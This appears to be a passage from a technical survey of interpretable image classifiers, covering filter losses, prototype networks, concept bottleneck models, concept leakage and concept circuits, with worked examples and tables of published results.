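The mask hides a mixed response, while the filter loss discourages the filter from producing one. The loss starts from how well a feature map fits each template $T$, which is the sum of their products turned into a likelihood:

$$p(x \mid T) = \frac{1}{Z_T} \exp\Big(\sum_{ij} x_{ij} t_{ij}\Big)$$

The constant $Z_T$ adds up the same exponential over all the training feature maps. In the example, the sum inside the exponential is 1.2τ for the template centred on the head, −7.6τ for the one centred on the leg and −16τ for the negative template. If the filter stopped responding to the leg, the head template's sum would rise to 6.2τ and the leg template's would fall to −11τ, so the map would indicate the head much more clearly.

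The filter loss is minus the mutual information between the set of feature maps, $\mathbf{X}$, and the set of templates, $\mathbf{T}$:

$$\text{Loss}_f = -MI(\mathbf{X};\mathbf{T}) = -\sum_{T} p(T) \sum_{x} p(x \mid T) \log \frac{p(x \mid T)}{p(x)}$$

Mutual information measures how much a feature map reveals about which template applies. Zhang and colleagues chose the prior probabilities $p(T)$ so that all $n^2+1$ templates are equally likely. They then rewrote the loss in terms of entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

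$$\text{Loss}_f = -H(\mathbf{T}) + H(\mathbf{T}' \mid \mathbf{X}) + \sum_x p(\mathbf{T}^+, x)\, H(\mathbf{T}^+ \mid X = x)$$

$H(\mathbf{T})$ is constant, so training can reduce only the other two terms. In the inter-category entropy, $H(\mathbf{T}' \mid \mathbf{X})$, $\mathbf{T}'$ has two options: all the positive templates grouped together, or $T^-$. This entropy is low when the map makes clear whether the image belongs to the filter's category, so reducing it trains the filter to respond strongly to one kind of animal and not to others. The spatial entropy, $H(\mathbf{T}^+ \mid X = x)$, is the uncertainty about where the part is, given that it is present. It is low when the map has a single peak.

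Suppose a map gives probability 0.2 to the negative template, 0.4 to the head and 0.4 to the leg. The inter-category entropy of this 0.2–0.8 split is 0.72 bits. The spatial entropy is 1 bit, because head and leg are equally likely, and weighting it by the 0.8 probability that the part is present gives 0.8 bits. If the leg's probability moved to the head, the spatial term would drop to zero and the inter-category term would stay at 0.72 bits.

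In practice, training assigns each filter to the category whose images activate it most. On those images, the loss tends to strengthen responses near the peak and weaken those farther away. On all other images, it weakens every response. But neither entropy depends on whether the peak falls on the same part in every image. A filter that responded only to the head in half the images and only to a leg in the rest would have low spatial entropy in every image. Consistency across images has to come from the filter's weights, which tend to make it respond to similar shapes.

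### Results on 37 kinds of animal

Zhang and colleagues modified four image classifiers: AlexNet, VGG-M, VGG-S and VGG-16. In each, they applied the mask and loss to the top convolutional layer and added another layer of the same kind above it. They tested the networks on the same three animal datasets as the explanatory graph, which cover 37 categories if all the birds in CUB-200-2011 count as one. The task for most networks was again to distinguish cropped images of one kind of animal from other images.

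They measured part interpretability by keeping the strongest 0.5% of a filter's responses and projecting them onto the image. They counted a match when the overlap between this region and a labelled part was more than 0.2 of their union. A filter's score is the share of images in which it matches its best part. They also measured location instability, the metric used for explanatory graphs. These are the averages for single-animal networks on VOC Part, with the ordinary network first and the interpretable one second:

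| Network | Part interpretability | Location instability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.348 → 0.654 | 0.140 → 0.088 | 95.40% → 93.93% |
| VGG-M | 0.357 → 0.708 | 0.141 → 0.088 | 96.82% → 94.17% |
| VGG-S | 0.257 → 0.390 | 0.139 → 0.089 | 97.74% → 95.47% |
| VGG-16 | 0.495 → 0.770 | 0.139 → 0.096 | 98.66% → 95.39% |

Instability fell by similar amounts for the thirty ILSVRC animal categories and by about half for birds. Part interpretability rose for every animal and network except sheep in VGG-S, where it fell from 0.287 to 0.251.

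The ordinary networks made few errors, so even small losses in accuracy were large relative increases in error. VGG-16's error rate more than tripled, from 1.34% to 4.61%. The interpretable versions did better, however, at distinguishing several animals. On the six VOC animals, accuracy rose from 81.93% to 88.03% for VGG-M and from 89.71% to 91.60% for VGG-16. Zhang and colleagues suggest that clearer filters early in training made later learning easier. But the interpretable networks also had an extra convolutional layer, and the accuracy comparison doesn't include an ordinary network with the same addition.

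The experiments did not include residual networks. Skip connections in these networks add a layer's input back to its output, so a single feature map can contain the patterns of several filters. A loss on that map would then act on more than one filter's pattern.

### Separating the mask from the loss

*Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) extended the study. It still left out residual networks but added two useful comparisons: an ordinary network with the extra layer, and a network with the mask but no filter loss. The table gives location instability in the top layer on VOC Part.

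| Network | Ordinary | Extra ordinary layer | Mask only | Mask and filter loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.140 | 0.136 | 0.089 | 0.088 |
| VGG-M | 0.141 | 0.133 | 0.090 | 0.088 |
| VGG-S | 0.139 | 0.127 | 0.090 | 0.089 |
| VGG-16 | 0.139 | 0.125 | 0.094 | 0.096 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from the mask, although the original paper presents the loss as the main idea. The mask cannot move the peak of the map it is applied to, so it must stabilize the top layer in another way, probably by shrinking each map from the layer below to one patch before the top layer receives it. In that lower layer, the mask alone reduced VGG-16's instability only from 0.139 to 0.134, and adding the loss reduced it to 0.126.

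The mask also seems to account for much of the lost accuracy. With the mask alone, AlexNet, VGG-M and VGG-S scored between 93.1% and 94.0% on VOC Part. Leaving out the loss did not help VGG-M or VGG-S, and it improved AlexNet's score only negligibly. Only VGG-16 did clearly better without the loss, at 97.02%.

The filter loss has a clearer effect on how concentrated the responses are before masking. Zhang and colleagues measured this as semantic purity, the share of a filter's total response that falls where the mask is positive. In the 5 × 5 example, it is 11/16, or 0.69. On VOC Part, the loss raised average purity from 0.370 to 0.566 in VGG-16 and from 0.253 to 0.465 in VGG-M. It also made filters more specific to one animal. Without the loss, filters in a VGG-16 trained on all six animals had an average peak response about 3 times as strong on their own category as on the others. The loss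 raised that ratio to nearly 12.

Other added experiments tested whether individual filters were useful. The peak response of a single filter distinguished birds from random images with an average accuracy of 82.4% in the interpretable VGG-16, compared with 72.1% in the ordinary one. The researchers also named the parts by hand and found the filters unevenly distributed among them. In the cat network, 56% of the filters represented eyes and 33% the nose and mouth. In the horse network, 75% represented the torso. The loss acts on each filter separately and does not prevent many filters from representing the same part.

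### A decision tree for the network's predictions

A filter with a clear meaning still leaves open how much that filter matters to the answer. *Interpreting CNNs via Decision Trees* addresses this by breaking each prediction into contributions from the filters. The layers above the last convolutional layer are fully connected, meaning that every unit takes input from all units below. With negative values replaced by zero, these layers behave as a linear function in the neighbourhood of any one image, so the class score $y$ for that image is

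$$y = \sum_{h,w,d} g^{(h,w,d)} x^{(h,w,d)} + b, \qquad g = \frac{\partial y}{\partial x}$$

where $x^{(h,w,d)}$ is the response of filter $d$ at position $(h,w)$. This equation is exact for that image. The method then uses the fact that each filter should have only one peak and reduces each map to a single number, which gives the approximation $y \approx g^{\mathsf T}x + b$ with one weight and one signal per filter. Filter $d$ contributes $g_d x_d$. The researchers call the weight vector $g$, scaled to length 1, the rationale of the prediction.

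Thousands of separate rationales would be unreadable, so the method groups similar ones:

1. It starts with a root and gives it one child for every training image of the animal. Each child stores that image's rationale.
2. It merges two children of the root into a new node. The node's weight vector is the unit vector with the greatest total cosine similarity to the rationales of all its images. A second fitting step drops filters that contribute little.
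3. It repeats the merging, each time choosing the pair that most improves an objective, relative to the number of images involved. The objective rewards separating the animal from other images and penalises the number of nodes directly below the root. Merging stops when no pair improves it.

Suppose one filter represents the head and another the torso, and two images have the rationales (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) over these filters. Merging them gives a node with the rationale (0.71, 0.71). If the filters' signals in the first image are 2 and 1, that image's own rationale gives contributions of 1.6 for the head and 0.6 for the torso, while the merged node gives 1.41 and 0.71. The merged node represents what the two images have in common, but is slightly inaccurate for each.

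To explain a new prediction, the method computes the image's rationale and moves down the tree from the root, choosing at each step the child whose weights are most similar to the rationale. A node near the top might represent standing birds of many species, and one lower down a single species in a particular pose. Each node on the path lists how much every filter contributed. Once a person has assigned each filter to a part, these contributions can be added up by part to show, for example, how much of the score came from the head. Choosing a branch requires the network's gradient, rather than the direct tests of the image used in an ordinary decision tree, so the tree cannot replace the network.

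The results for VGG-16 on the thirty ILSVRC animals show how much information the summary loses. Fit is the overlap between a node's filter contributions and those from the image's own rationale, where 1 means the two are identical. In the two-filter example, fit is about 0.87.

| | Network | 2nd layer of tree | 10th layer | 100th layer | Leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of nodes | – | 4.8 | 69.1 | 402.1 | one per image |
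| Classification accuracy | 96.7% | 94.4% | 88.7% | 88.7% | 87.8% |
| Fit of contributions | – | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.65 | 1.00 |

The second layer is the most readable, with about five patterns of reasoning per animal, and it loses only 2.3 percentage points of accuracy. But its fit is only 0.23, so it gives a poor account of which filters mattered for a particular image. The other three networks had second-layer fits between 0.33 and 0.47. At the leaves, the fit is perfect because each leaf is one image's own rationale, but accuracy is lowest. The researchers explain that the tree looks for patterns shared by images of the animal and ignores the negative images.

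The tree's accuracy also does not measure its fidelity to the network, because accuracy compares the tree's predictions with the true labels. If the network is right on 96.7% of the images and the tree on 94.4%, they could disagree on 2.3% to 8.9% of them.

In one test, the researchers intervened on the network by removing the responses of all the filters assigned to a part. They recorded how much the score changed and compared the change with the tree's estimate. For birds, the second layer's errors averaged 1.3% of the mean score. This is encouraging but hard to judge without knowing the typical size of a part's contribution. A single filter in the paper's illustration contributes between 0.7% and 2.3%. The researchers describe the tree as an approximate explanation, partly because the filter loss makes each filter represent a part only roughly.

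### Objections to one part per filter

As with the explanatory graph, location instability favours the method, because both the mask and the loss encourage a filter's responses to concentrate. Purity measures that concentration directly. The mask can also improve part interpretability, which uses human-drawn outlines, because a compact patch overlaps a head more easily when scattered responses elsewhere are removed. The single-filter classification test is less vulnerable to this objection, but it shows that a filter is useful for recognising birds, not that it represents one part. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that measuring interpretability remains an open problem, and note that location instability would fail on a snake, because the distance between its head and tail keeps changing.

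A more basic objection is that the method imposes one part per filter on a network that might otherwise work differently. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, provide evidence on the related demand that each filter respond to one class. They added a term to the loss that could raise or lower class selectivity, defined for each filter as

$$SI = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

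where $\mu_{\max}$ is the filter's average response to its favourite class and $\mu_{-\max}$ its average response to the rest. Lowering selectivity improved the accuracy of one residual network, ResNet18, by over 2 percentage points on a dataset of small photographs. In another, they cut selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without any loss. Raising it, even slightly, reduced accuracy in every network they tried. Leavitt and Morcos also checked that low-selectivity networks had not simply moved the same selectivity into combinations of filters.

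These results are evidence against the idea that a good network would learn single-class filters anyway. They do not cover single-part filters, and they conflict with the accuracy gains that Zhang and colleagues reported for several animals, although the extra layer may explain those gains. A defender can reply that an interpretable CNN is designed to be interpretable and need not show what ordinary networks learn. In that case, its value depends on how much accuracy it loses and whether its filters represent what they appear to represent.

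Like the explanatory graph, the design leaves out textures, here because the loss suppresses any shape that repeats across an animal. It also assumes that categories do not share parts, which might be reasonable for the eyes of cats and dogs but would be odd for the wheels of cars and lorries. Zhang and colleagues add that the image must contain a single object, and that a network with many classes would have few filters for each class unless it had a great many in total. They also found that slightly smaller pixel changes could fool the interpretable networks than ordinary ones, and attributed this to the missing textures.

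### Later variants

Shen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*, dropped the templates. Their method sorts the filters of a layer into groups $A_1, \dots, A_K$ and trains those in a group to respond in the same places. The similarity of two filters is the correlation between their feature maps across images, plus 1 to keep it from being negative. For group $A_k$, let $W_k$ be the total similarity among the group's own filters, and let $U_k$ be the total similarity between those filters and every filter in the layer. The loss is

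$$\text{Loss} = -\left(\frac{W_1}{U_1} + \dots + \frac{W_K}{U_K}\right)$$

Each fraction grows when filters respond similarly to others in their own group and differently from those in other groups. Training alternates between adjusting the weights and regrouping the filters with spectral clustering, a standard algorithm for this kind of objective. Because the filters don't have to match a template, a group can represent a long neck, an irregular wing or a patch of sky, whereas the earlier filters were limited to small, ball-like areas.

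Shen and colleagues also applied both methods to residual networks. These are the accuracies on single VOC animals:

| Network | Ordinary | Interpretable CNN | Compositional CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 98.66% | 95.39% | 97.12% |
| ResNet-18 | 97.77% | 93.30% | 96.90% |
| DenseNet-121 | 98.29% | 96.55% | 97.52% |

The compositional version recovers part or most of the lost accuracy. But with all six animals at once, the compositional VGG-16 reached only 87.51%, below both the ordinary network (89.71%) and the interpretable CNN (91.60%). To compare clarity, Shen and colleagues measured how widely a filter's responses spread over labelled regions such as head, torso, legs and background. At equal coverage of the image, compositional filters responded to one region more consistently than either alternative. Ordinary filters were hardly more consistent than feature maps shuffled at random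 between images.

But the grouping loss rewards filters for agreeing with each other, even if each filter represents several parts. If every filter in a group responded to both the head and the legs, they would agree perfectly, and the loss would not push them to separate the two. The experiments suggest that this is uncommon, though the researchers show a few filters without a clear meaning.

Other variants train each filter to represent one class or a few, instead of an object part. *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters* (Liang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) uses a table of gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that measure how strongly each filter belongs to each class. In some training rounds, the gates block the filters that do not belong to the image's class, and the network learns to classify the image with the remaining filters. Similar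 classes can share a filter, which the interpretable CNN does not allow.

Liang and colleagues then tested the gates by removing filters from a small residual network. After they removed the filters with a gate value above 0.5 for "plane", the network could no longer recognise planes. An ordinary network still recognised planes after losing the 10% of its filters that responded most to them. The gates therefore identify filters necessary for recognising a given class, which is stronger evidence about the network's computation than a steady peak. They do not show what those filters detect in the picture.

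Guo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *PICNN*, learned the probabilities of assigning each filter to each class. They point out that interpretable and compositional CNNs still need a post-hoc step to find out what each filter has learned, whereas a class-specific filter is already labelled with its class. Their version of ResNet-18 was nearly as accurate as the ordinary network on ten classes, at 95.1% against 95.2%. The gap grew with the number of classes, to 72.4% against 75.5% on a dataset with 100 classes and 55.5% against 61.9% on one with 200.

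## Networks that decide through prototypes or named concepts

The filter loss pushes each filter towards one object part, but the layers above can still combine the filters in ways that are hard to follow. Two other designs make the network base its decision on a layer of numbers that a person can interpret. In a prototypical part network, or ProtoPNet, those numbers measure how closely parts of the image resemble patches of training photographs. In a concept bottleneck model, they are scores for concepts that people have named, such as "bone spur".

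### Similarity to training patches

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, added a prototype layer to standard image classifiers and trained them to tell apart the 200 bird species in CUB-200-2011. The convolutional layers turn a photograph into a 7 × 7 grid with a vector $z$ at each position. A prototype $p_j$ is a vector of the same length, and each species has ten of them. For each prototype, the network finds the closest vector in the grid and converts the distance into a similarity score:

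$$s_j = \max_{z} \log \frac{\|z - p_j\|^2 + 1}{\|z - p_j\|^2 + \epsilon}$$

The small constant ε keeps the score finite when the distance is zero. If ε is negligible, a squared distance of 0.01 gives a score of 4.6 and a squared distance of 1 gives 0.7. The score for species $k$ is a weighted sum of the similarities:

$$y_k = \sum_j w_{kj}\, s_j$$

In one photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the head scored 6.499 against a head prototype and the wing scored 4.392 against a wing prototype. If both scores had a weight of 1, together they would add 10.891 to the total score for that species.

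Training has three stages:

1. The network learns its convolutional layers and prototypes together, with the final weights fixed at 1 for a species' own prototypes and −0.5 for all others. The loss draws some patch of each image towards a prototype of the correct species and keeps patches away from the prototypes of other species.
2. Each prototype moves to the nearest patch vector from the training images of its species, $p_j \leftarrow \arg\min_{z \in Z_j} \|z - p_j\|$, where $Z_j$ contains all those vectors. This step, called projection, gives every prototype a real patch that can serve as its picture.
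3. The network adjusts the final weights and pushes those for other species' prototypes towards zero, so that it relies less on what the bird does not resemble.

Projection could change the network's answers. Chen and colleagues proved that a correct answer stays correct if the prototypes move little enough and the correct species scores far enough above the others. The network's accuracy ranged from 3.5 percentage points lower to 2.9 points higher than that of the same classifier without prototypes.

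### Predicting named concepts first

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived an older design in which one function, $g$, predicts concepts from the image and another, $f$, predicts the answer from the concepts alone:

$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$$

Unlike ProtoPNet, a concept bottleneck model needs training images with concept labels. Koh and colleagues used ten clinical concepts to grade arthritis in knee X-rays and 112 attributes, such as wing colour, to identify bird species in the CUB dataset.

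Here is an invented example with three concepts, in which $f$ is a weighted sum that gives a grade from 0 to 3:

| Concept | Weight | Predicted score | Contribution | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone spur | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.08 | 0 |
| Narrowed joint space | 1.4 | 0.8 | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| Calcification | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| **Grade** | | | **2.24** | **1.16** |

A radiologist notices that the supposed bone spur is a flaw in the X-ray and sets the bone spur score to 0, which lowers the grade from 2.24 to 1.16. Researchers call this kind of correction a concept intervention.

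Correcting one concept can make the prediction worse if another concept is still wrong. Suppose the knee has a narrowed joint space and calcification, so the right grade is 1.4 + 0.4 = 1.8. The original prediction was 0.44 too high. Removing the false bone spur makes it 0.64 too low, because the spur had been making up for the missed calcification.

On average, corrections helped in most of the models Koh and colleagues tested. Correcting two concepts per X-ray reduced the root mean square error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The benefit depended on the training method. In independent training, $f$ learns to predict the answer from the true concepts. In sequential training, it learns from the concepts predicted by an already trained $g$. Joint training fits both functions at once, minimising the answer error plus λ times the concept error. The joint model misidentified 19.9% of birds, compared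 with 24.0% for the independent model and 17.5% for an ordinary network. However, the independent model gained more from corrections than the joint model did. In a joint X-ray model with λ = 0.01, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased the error.

### What the architecture guarantees

In both designs, the network decides using only the numbers in the readable layer. Two images that produce the same numbers must therefore get the same answer, and anyone with the final weights can calculate how changing one number would affect it. The explanation has perfect fidelity because it is part of the network. This is an advantage over post-hoc extraction and one reason why Cynthia Rudin, who helped design ProtoPNet, favours interpretable models for high-stakes decisions.

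The architecture does not guarantee that the numbers represent what their labels name. *This looks like what?* (2025), a review of prototype models, gives three grounds on which researchers call ProtoPNet inherently interpretable: its final layer is linear, it decides only from the prototypes, and the prototypes represent meaningful parts of the data. The architecture ensures the first two, but the third depends on what the convolutional layers have learned. Similarly, the formula $f(g(x))$ does not make the score labelled "bone spur" depend on bone spurs, and training encourages that link only as far as the labelled examples require it.

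### Patches that look alike only to the network

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, tested whether ProtoPNet and people agree about which patches are similar. In their first experiment, they took a photograph and a prototype that matched it well, such as a bird's head, and searched for a tiny change to the pixels, at most 8/255 of the brightness range, that would make the prototype match another place better, such as the bird's stomach. They tried this with the five best-matching prototypes for each of 200 correctly classified photographs and counted a success if the best match moved for any of the five. The attack succeeded on 99.5% of photographs for a network based on ResNet-18 and 93.0% for one based on ResNet-34.

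Such noise has to be crafted, and similar noise also fools ordinary classifiers. In their second experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues tested a problem that could arise by accident. They saved the photographs of 100 of the 200 species as low-quality JPEG files, a change that people barely notice. Networks trained on this mixture scored 80–82% on test photographs with the same compression pattern, but only 45–50% on the originals. The networks had learned to rely on traces of compression, while their explanations still showed pairs of similar-looking bird parts.

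Both problems have partial remedies. Training on deliberately perturbed images cut the success rate of the first attack to 34.0% and 27.0%, but it also cut accuracy from 75.8% to 56.3% and from 79.6% to 58.8%. Compressing training images at random, regardless of species, reduced the JPEG problem with much less loss of accuracy. Accuracy was 75–78% with or without compression, compared with 76–80% for networks trained on the original photographs. The similarity scores also became steadier, though not completely steady.

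More recent methods are designed to find prototypes that look more like the input image. *Engram Memory Network* (2026) reports an average improvement of 17.06% over the best competing method across five datasets, on two automatic measures that approximate human judgements of visual similarity. But the resemblance between an image and a prototype is weak evidence about why the network matched them, since the pairs in the JPEG experiment also looked alike.

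### Concepts predicted from the wrong part

Concept bottlenecks have a similar problem. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) used saliency maps to see which pixels influenced each concept score in the bird models. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the maps for "leg colour" missed the leg. This happened with both joint and independent training. Saliency maps are imperfect evidence, as Margeloiu and colleagues acknowledge, but a later study reached a similar conclusion using a different method.

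Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, traced part of the problem to the labels. Koh and colleagues had given all birds of a species the same concept labels by majority vote, so a photograph can be labelled with a wing colour even if the wing is hidden. These labels agree with the annotations of individual photographs only about 82% of the time. A model that reported only what was visible would therefore score about 82% against them, allowing for annotators' mistakes. The models of Koh and colleagues scored about 97%, most likely by recognising the species and inferring its usual attributes.

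To restrict what each concept score could depend on, Saralajew and colleagues then replaced the usual ResNet-50 with BagNet-33, in which the vector at each grid position depends on only 33 × 33 pixels. In a normal deep network, that vector can depend on most of the image, so the box that ProtoPNet draws around a matching patch may not contain everything that produced the match. They measured how much the concept scores revealed about the species by training a linear classifier on those scores alone. Its accuracy fell from 72% with ResNet-50 to 43% with BagNet-33. The best classifier trained on the human annotations of individual photographs reached 37.5%, so most of the information that the ResNet-50 scores carried beyond those annotations had evidently come from outside the local patch.

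The restriction lowered concept accuracy from 95.8% to 90.4%, and the model's strongest responses still often fell in the wrong place. With species-level labels, the strongest response was near the correct part for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. The model often used the distinctive head to predict attributes of the body, wings and tail. With labels for individual photographs, the figures were 59% for heads and 46% for bodies, but only 8% for tails and 4% for legs.

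*Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) gives each concept a prototype and uses large pretrained models to guide the prototype towards relevant regions. This improved localisation at comparable accuracy. The guidance encourages the network to use local evidence but, unlike a limit on patch size, does not force it to.

### Extra information in a concept score

A concept score can also carry information beyond whether the concept is present, which researchers call leakage. In the arthritis example, scores of 0.6 and 0.9 for "bone spur" both count as "present" if the threshold is 0.5, but with a weight of 1.2 they change the grade by 0.72 and 1.08. A network could use this difference to encode how severe the arthritis looks overall without losing concept accuracy.

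Margeloiu and colleagues gave the X-ray model only one concept at a time. A predictor that received the true value of that concept had an error between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. The joint model's error was only 0.44 to 0.50, so its value for that concept must have carried other information about the grade.

Leakage can occur even if $g$ never sees the final answers during training, as Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They trained a network to recognise two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", on handwritten digits that included no 4s or 5s. A second network then had to decide from the two scores whether each digit was odd or even. The true concept values were always "no", so they could not help, but the second network was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A score for "is a 4" depends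 on how far an image lies from the boundary between 4s and other digits. That distance differs between, say, a 1 and a 9, so the scores preserve some information about which digit it is.

Missing concepts make leakage worse. In another test, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent quantities were positive, but the network had labelled concepts for only two of them. Mahinpei and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Predictions from the true values of the two concepts had an AUC of 0.875, while the jointly trained bottleneck reached 0.999. Adding an unlabelled unit for the missing quantity did not reliably help, because the unit did not consistently learn it.

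Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, proposed a direct measure. For concept $i$, it is the information that the predicted score gives about the answer beyond what the true concept value gives, as a share of the total uncertainty about the answer:

$$\text{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\; \frac{I(\hat{c}_i; y) - I(c_i; y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

Two models both predicted every concept and every answer correctly on a dataset of simple 3D shapes. Replacing all the predicted scores with the true concept values did not reduce one model's accuracy, but the other's fell to 67 percentage points below the accuracy attainable from those values. The leakage score distinguished the two models, although their concept accuracy was identical. Across eight datasets, the score's correlation with this kind of accuracy loss ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

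### Reducing leakage, and when to keep it

The simplest remedy is to round each score to 0 or 1 before it reaches $f$. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) found that this returned accuracy to about 50% on two-way tasks where the concepts contained no information about the answer. Rounding is less effective when there are many concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could capture a lot of information about the digits, and 112 rounded bird attributes can still identify a species.

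Another option is to penalise leakage during training. In *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), a penalty helped reduce task leakage by 30%, from 0.208 to 0.145, and roughly halved the error in the concept scores. Parisini and colleagues found that giving the concepts more weight in the loss also reduced leakage, but never eliminated it in the models with unrounded scores.

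A low leakage score is reassuring only if the model's decision passes through its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a score of 0.0017 for ECBM, against 0.0523 for a standard bottleneck, but ECBM predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts. In concept embedding models, the concept scores are an incomplete guide to the decision because each concept also has a vector, and $f$ uses the vectors. When Saralajew and colleagues blurred the relevant part of a bird, the species predicted by such a model changed in 19.4% of cases, but the concept score fell by an average of only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, which does little to explain the changes.

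Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that some leakage is worth keeping. Concept lists are usually incomplete, and a strict bottleneck cannot recognise reptiles well if nobody labelled scales. He proposes allowing extra information as long as the model stays accurate and still responds well to corrections, and training it for low error after someone has corrected every concept. This is a reasonable standard for a tool that people will use alongside their own judgement. We can then no longer claim that the listed concepts fully explain the answer, but that claim could not have been true of an accurate model with an incomplete list.

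In practice, few users will check hundreds of concepts, and good results after correcting all of them do not ensure good results after correcting only some. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), including Espinosa Zarlenga, examined the two conditions he had proposed for harmless leakage. The first is that the extra channel contains whatever the concepts lack for predicting the answer, and the second is that information about each labelled concept stays in that concept's own score. They proved that corrections can do arbitrarily large harm even when the first condition holds almost exactly and the second holds exactly. They therefore added a training penalty for any increase in error as concepts are corrected one after another. Together with Espinosa Zarlenga's objective, this penalty made harmful partial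 corrections substantially rarer and smaller while preserving the accuracy of both concepts and answers.

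## Graphs and circuits that trace concepts through the layers

Prototypes and concept bottlenecks require training a new network. To explain an existing one, researchers have returned to graphs, but the edges are now meant to show influence, which is how much a pattern in a later layer would change if a pattern in an earlier layer were weaker. The edges of an explanatory graph instead record steady distances between part patterns. Many researchers call the newer kind of graph a circuit, meaning a subset of a network's components and connections that carries out some behaviour.

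### Edges from gradients

Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024), in *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, objected that the earlier part graph covers only object parts, ties every pattern to a single filter and lacks meaningful edge weights. They build one graph per class from 50 example images, and its nodes can represent colours, textures and backgrounds as well as parts. Each node is a point in a layer's activation space, found in three steps:

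1. Starting at the top layer, the method groups the positions in each image's feature maps into regions. It then splits every region further using the features of the layer below, and continues downwards.
2. It cuts out each region, blacks out the rest of the picture and passes the result through the network again, so that the surroundings cannot affect the region's features.
3. It averages each region's features over all positions and clusters these averages across the 50 images. The centre of each cluster is a node.

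To score an edge, the method first trains a linear classifier to separate the earlier concept's regions from random images. The vector $V$ perpendicular to the classifier's boundary points towards the concept. Let $q$ be the centre of the later concept, $a$ the earlier layer's activation for one of that concept's regions, and $f$ the layers in between. The sensitivity is

$$S = -\nabla_a \|f(a) - q\| \cdot V$$

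The sensitivity is positive if a small step along $V$ brings the later activation closer to $q$. (Kowal and colleagues print the formula without the minus sign but interpret it this way.) The edge weight is the share of the later concept's regions that have a positive sensitivity.

In a VGG-16 network's graph for tow trucks, for example, edges run from "wheel" and "asphalt" to "wheel on the road". If a step towards "wheel" brought 45 of 50 regions closer to "wheel on the road", the edge would have a weight of 0.9. The weight ignores the size of the effect, so a concept that moves every region slightly closer scores 1. An unrelated direction scores 0.5 on average, so Kowal and colleagues repeat the calculation with different random images and drop edges that fail a significance test.

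They tested the nodes by subtracting one randomly chosen concept from the activations at each of four layers. Across 50 ImageNet classes, accuracy fell faster than when they subtracted random directions. They tested the edges less directly, by comparing the average strength of the paths from a concept to the class with the total class score that the network gave to the concept's regions. The two were positively correlated, but the total grows with the number of regions, and they did not change any connections in this test.

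The graph can suggest where an error arises. When a ResNet-50 mistook a tricycle for a rickshaw, most of the image's regions, including the background and a collapsible hood, lay closer to concepts in the rickshaw graph. Confirming that the hood caused the error would require altering its activations and checking whether the prediction changed.

### Circuits that start from one image

A concept direction usually spans many filters, so the connectome does not show which components represent a concept. *Granular Concept Circuits* (Kwon, Lee and Choi, 2025) uses individual filters as nodes and explains one image at a time. It starts with root filters, whose response to the image is in the top 1% of their own responses across the dataset, and searches forward from each root one layer at a time.

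Two scores decide whether a source filter $s$ connects to a target filter $t$ in the next layer. For the neuron sensitivity score, they set the source's feature map to zero and measure how far the target's activation falls, from $a_t$ to $a_t^{(-s)}$:

$$S_{NS}(s,t) = \frac{\max(0,\; a_t - a_t^{(-s)})}{\sum_{t'} \max(0,\; a_{t'} - a_{t'}^{(-s)})}$$

The semantic flow score compares the sets of images, $T_s$ and $T_t$, that activate the two filters most:

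$$S_{SF}(s,t) = \frac{|T_s \cap T_t|}{|T_s|}$$

An edge must pass a threshold on both scores. The sensitivity threshold comes from a statistical model of the largest scores, and the semantic threshold is the average over the target layer. In this invented example, the thresholds are 0.25 and 0.3, and each filter has ten top images:

| Target | Fall in activation | Sensitivity | Shared top images | Semantic flow | Edge |
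|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0.6 | 5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| B | 3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | No |
| C | 1 | 0.1 | 4 | 0.4 | No |
| D | −2 | 0 | 3 | 0.3 | No |

Filter B depends strongly on the source but gets no edge because the two respond to different images. Kwon and colleagues consider such links spurious, although a network may well combine features that look unrelated to us. The semantic score makes the circuit easier to read but may leave out part of the computation. The method also leaves out inhibition, as with filter D, and can miss redundant sources, since silencing only one of them may change nothing.

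Kwon and colleagues found 17 circuits in ResNet-50 for a photograph of a scoreboard, including one for the sky, one for flags and one for a clock. To test the circuits, they removed all the filters in them and measured the average class score, before conversion to a probability, over 100 ImageNet photographs. For comparison, they removed equal numbers of filters from outside the circuits or at random.

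| Network | Intact | Circuits removed | Outside filters removed | Random filters removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 17.17 | 6.41 | 16.12 | 15.66 |
| ResNet-101 | 17.46 | 6.18 | 14.58 | 13.80 |
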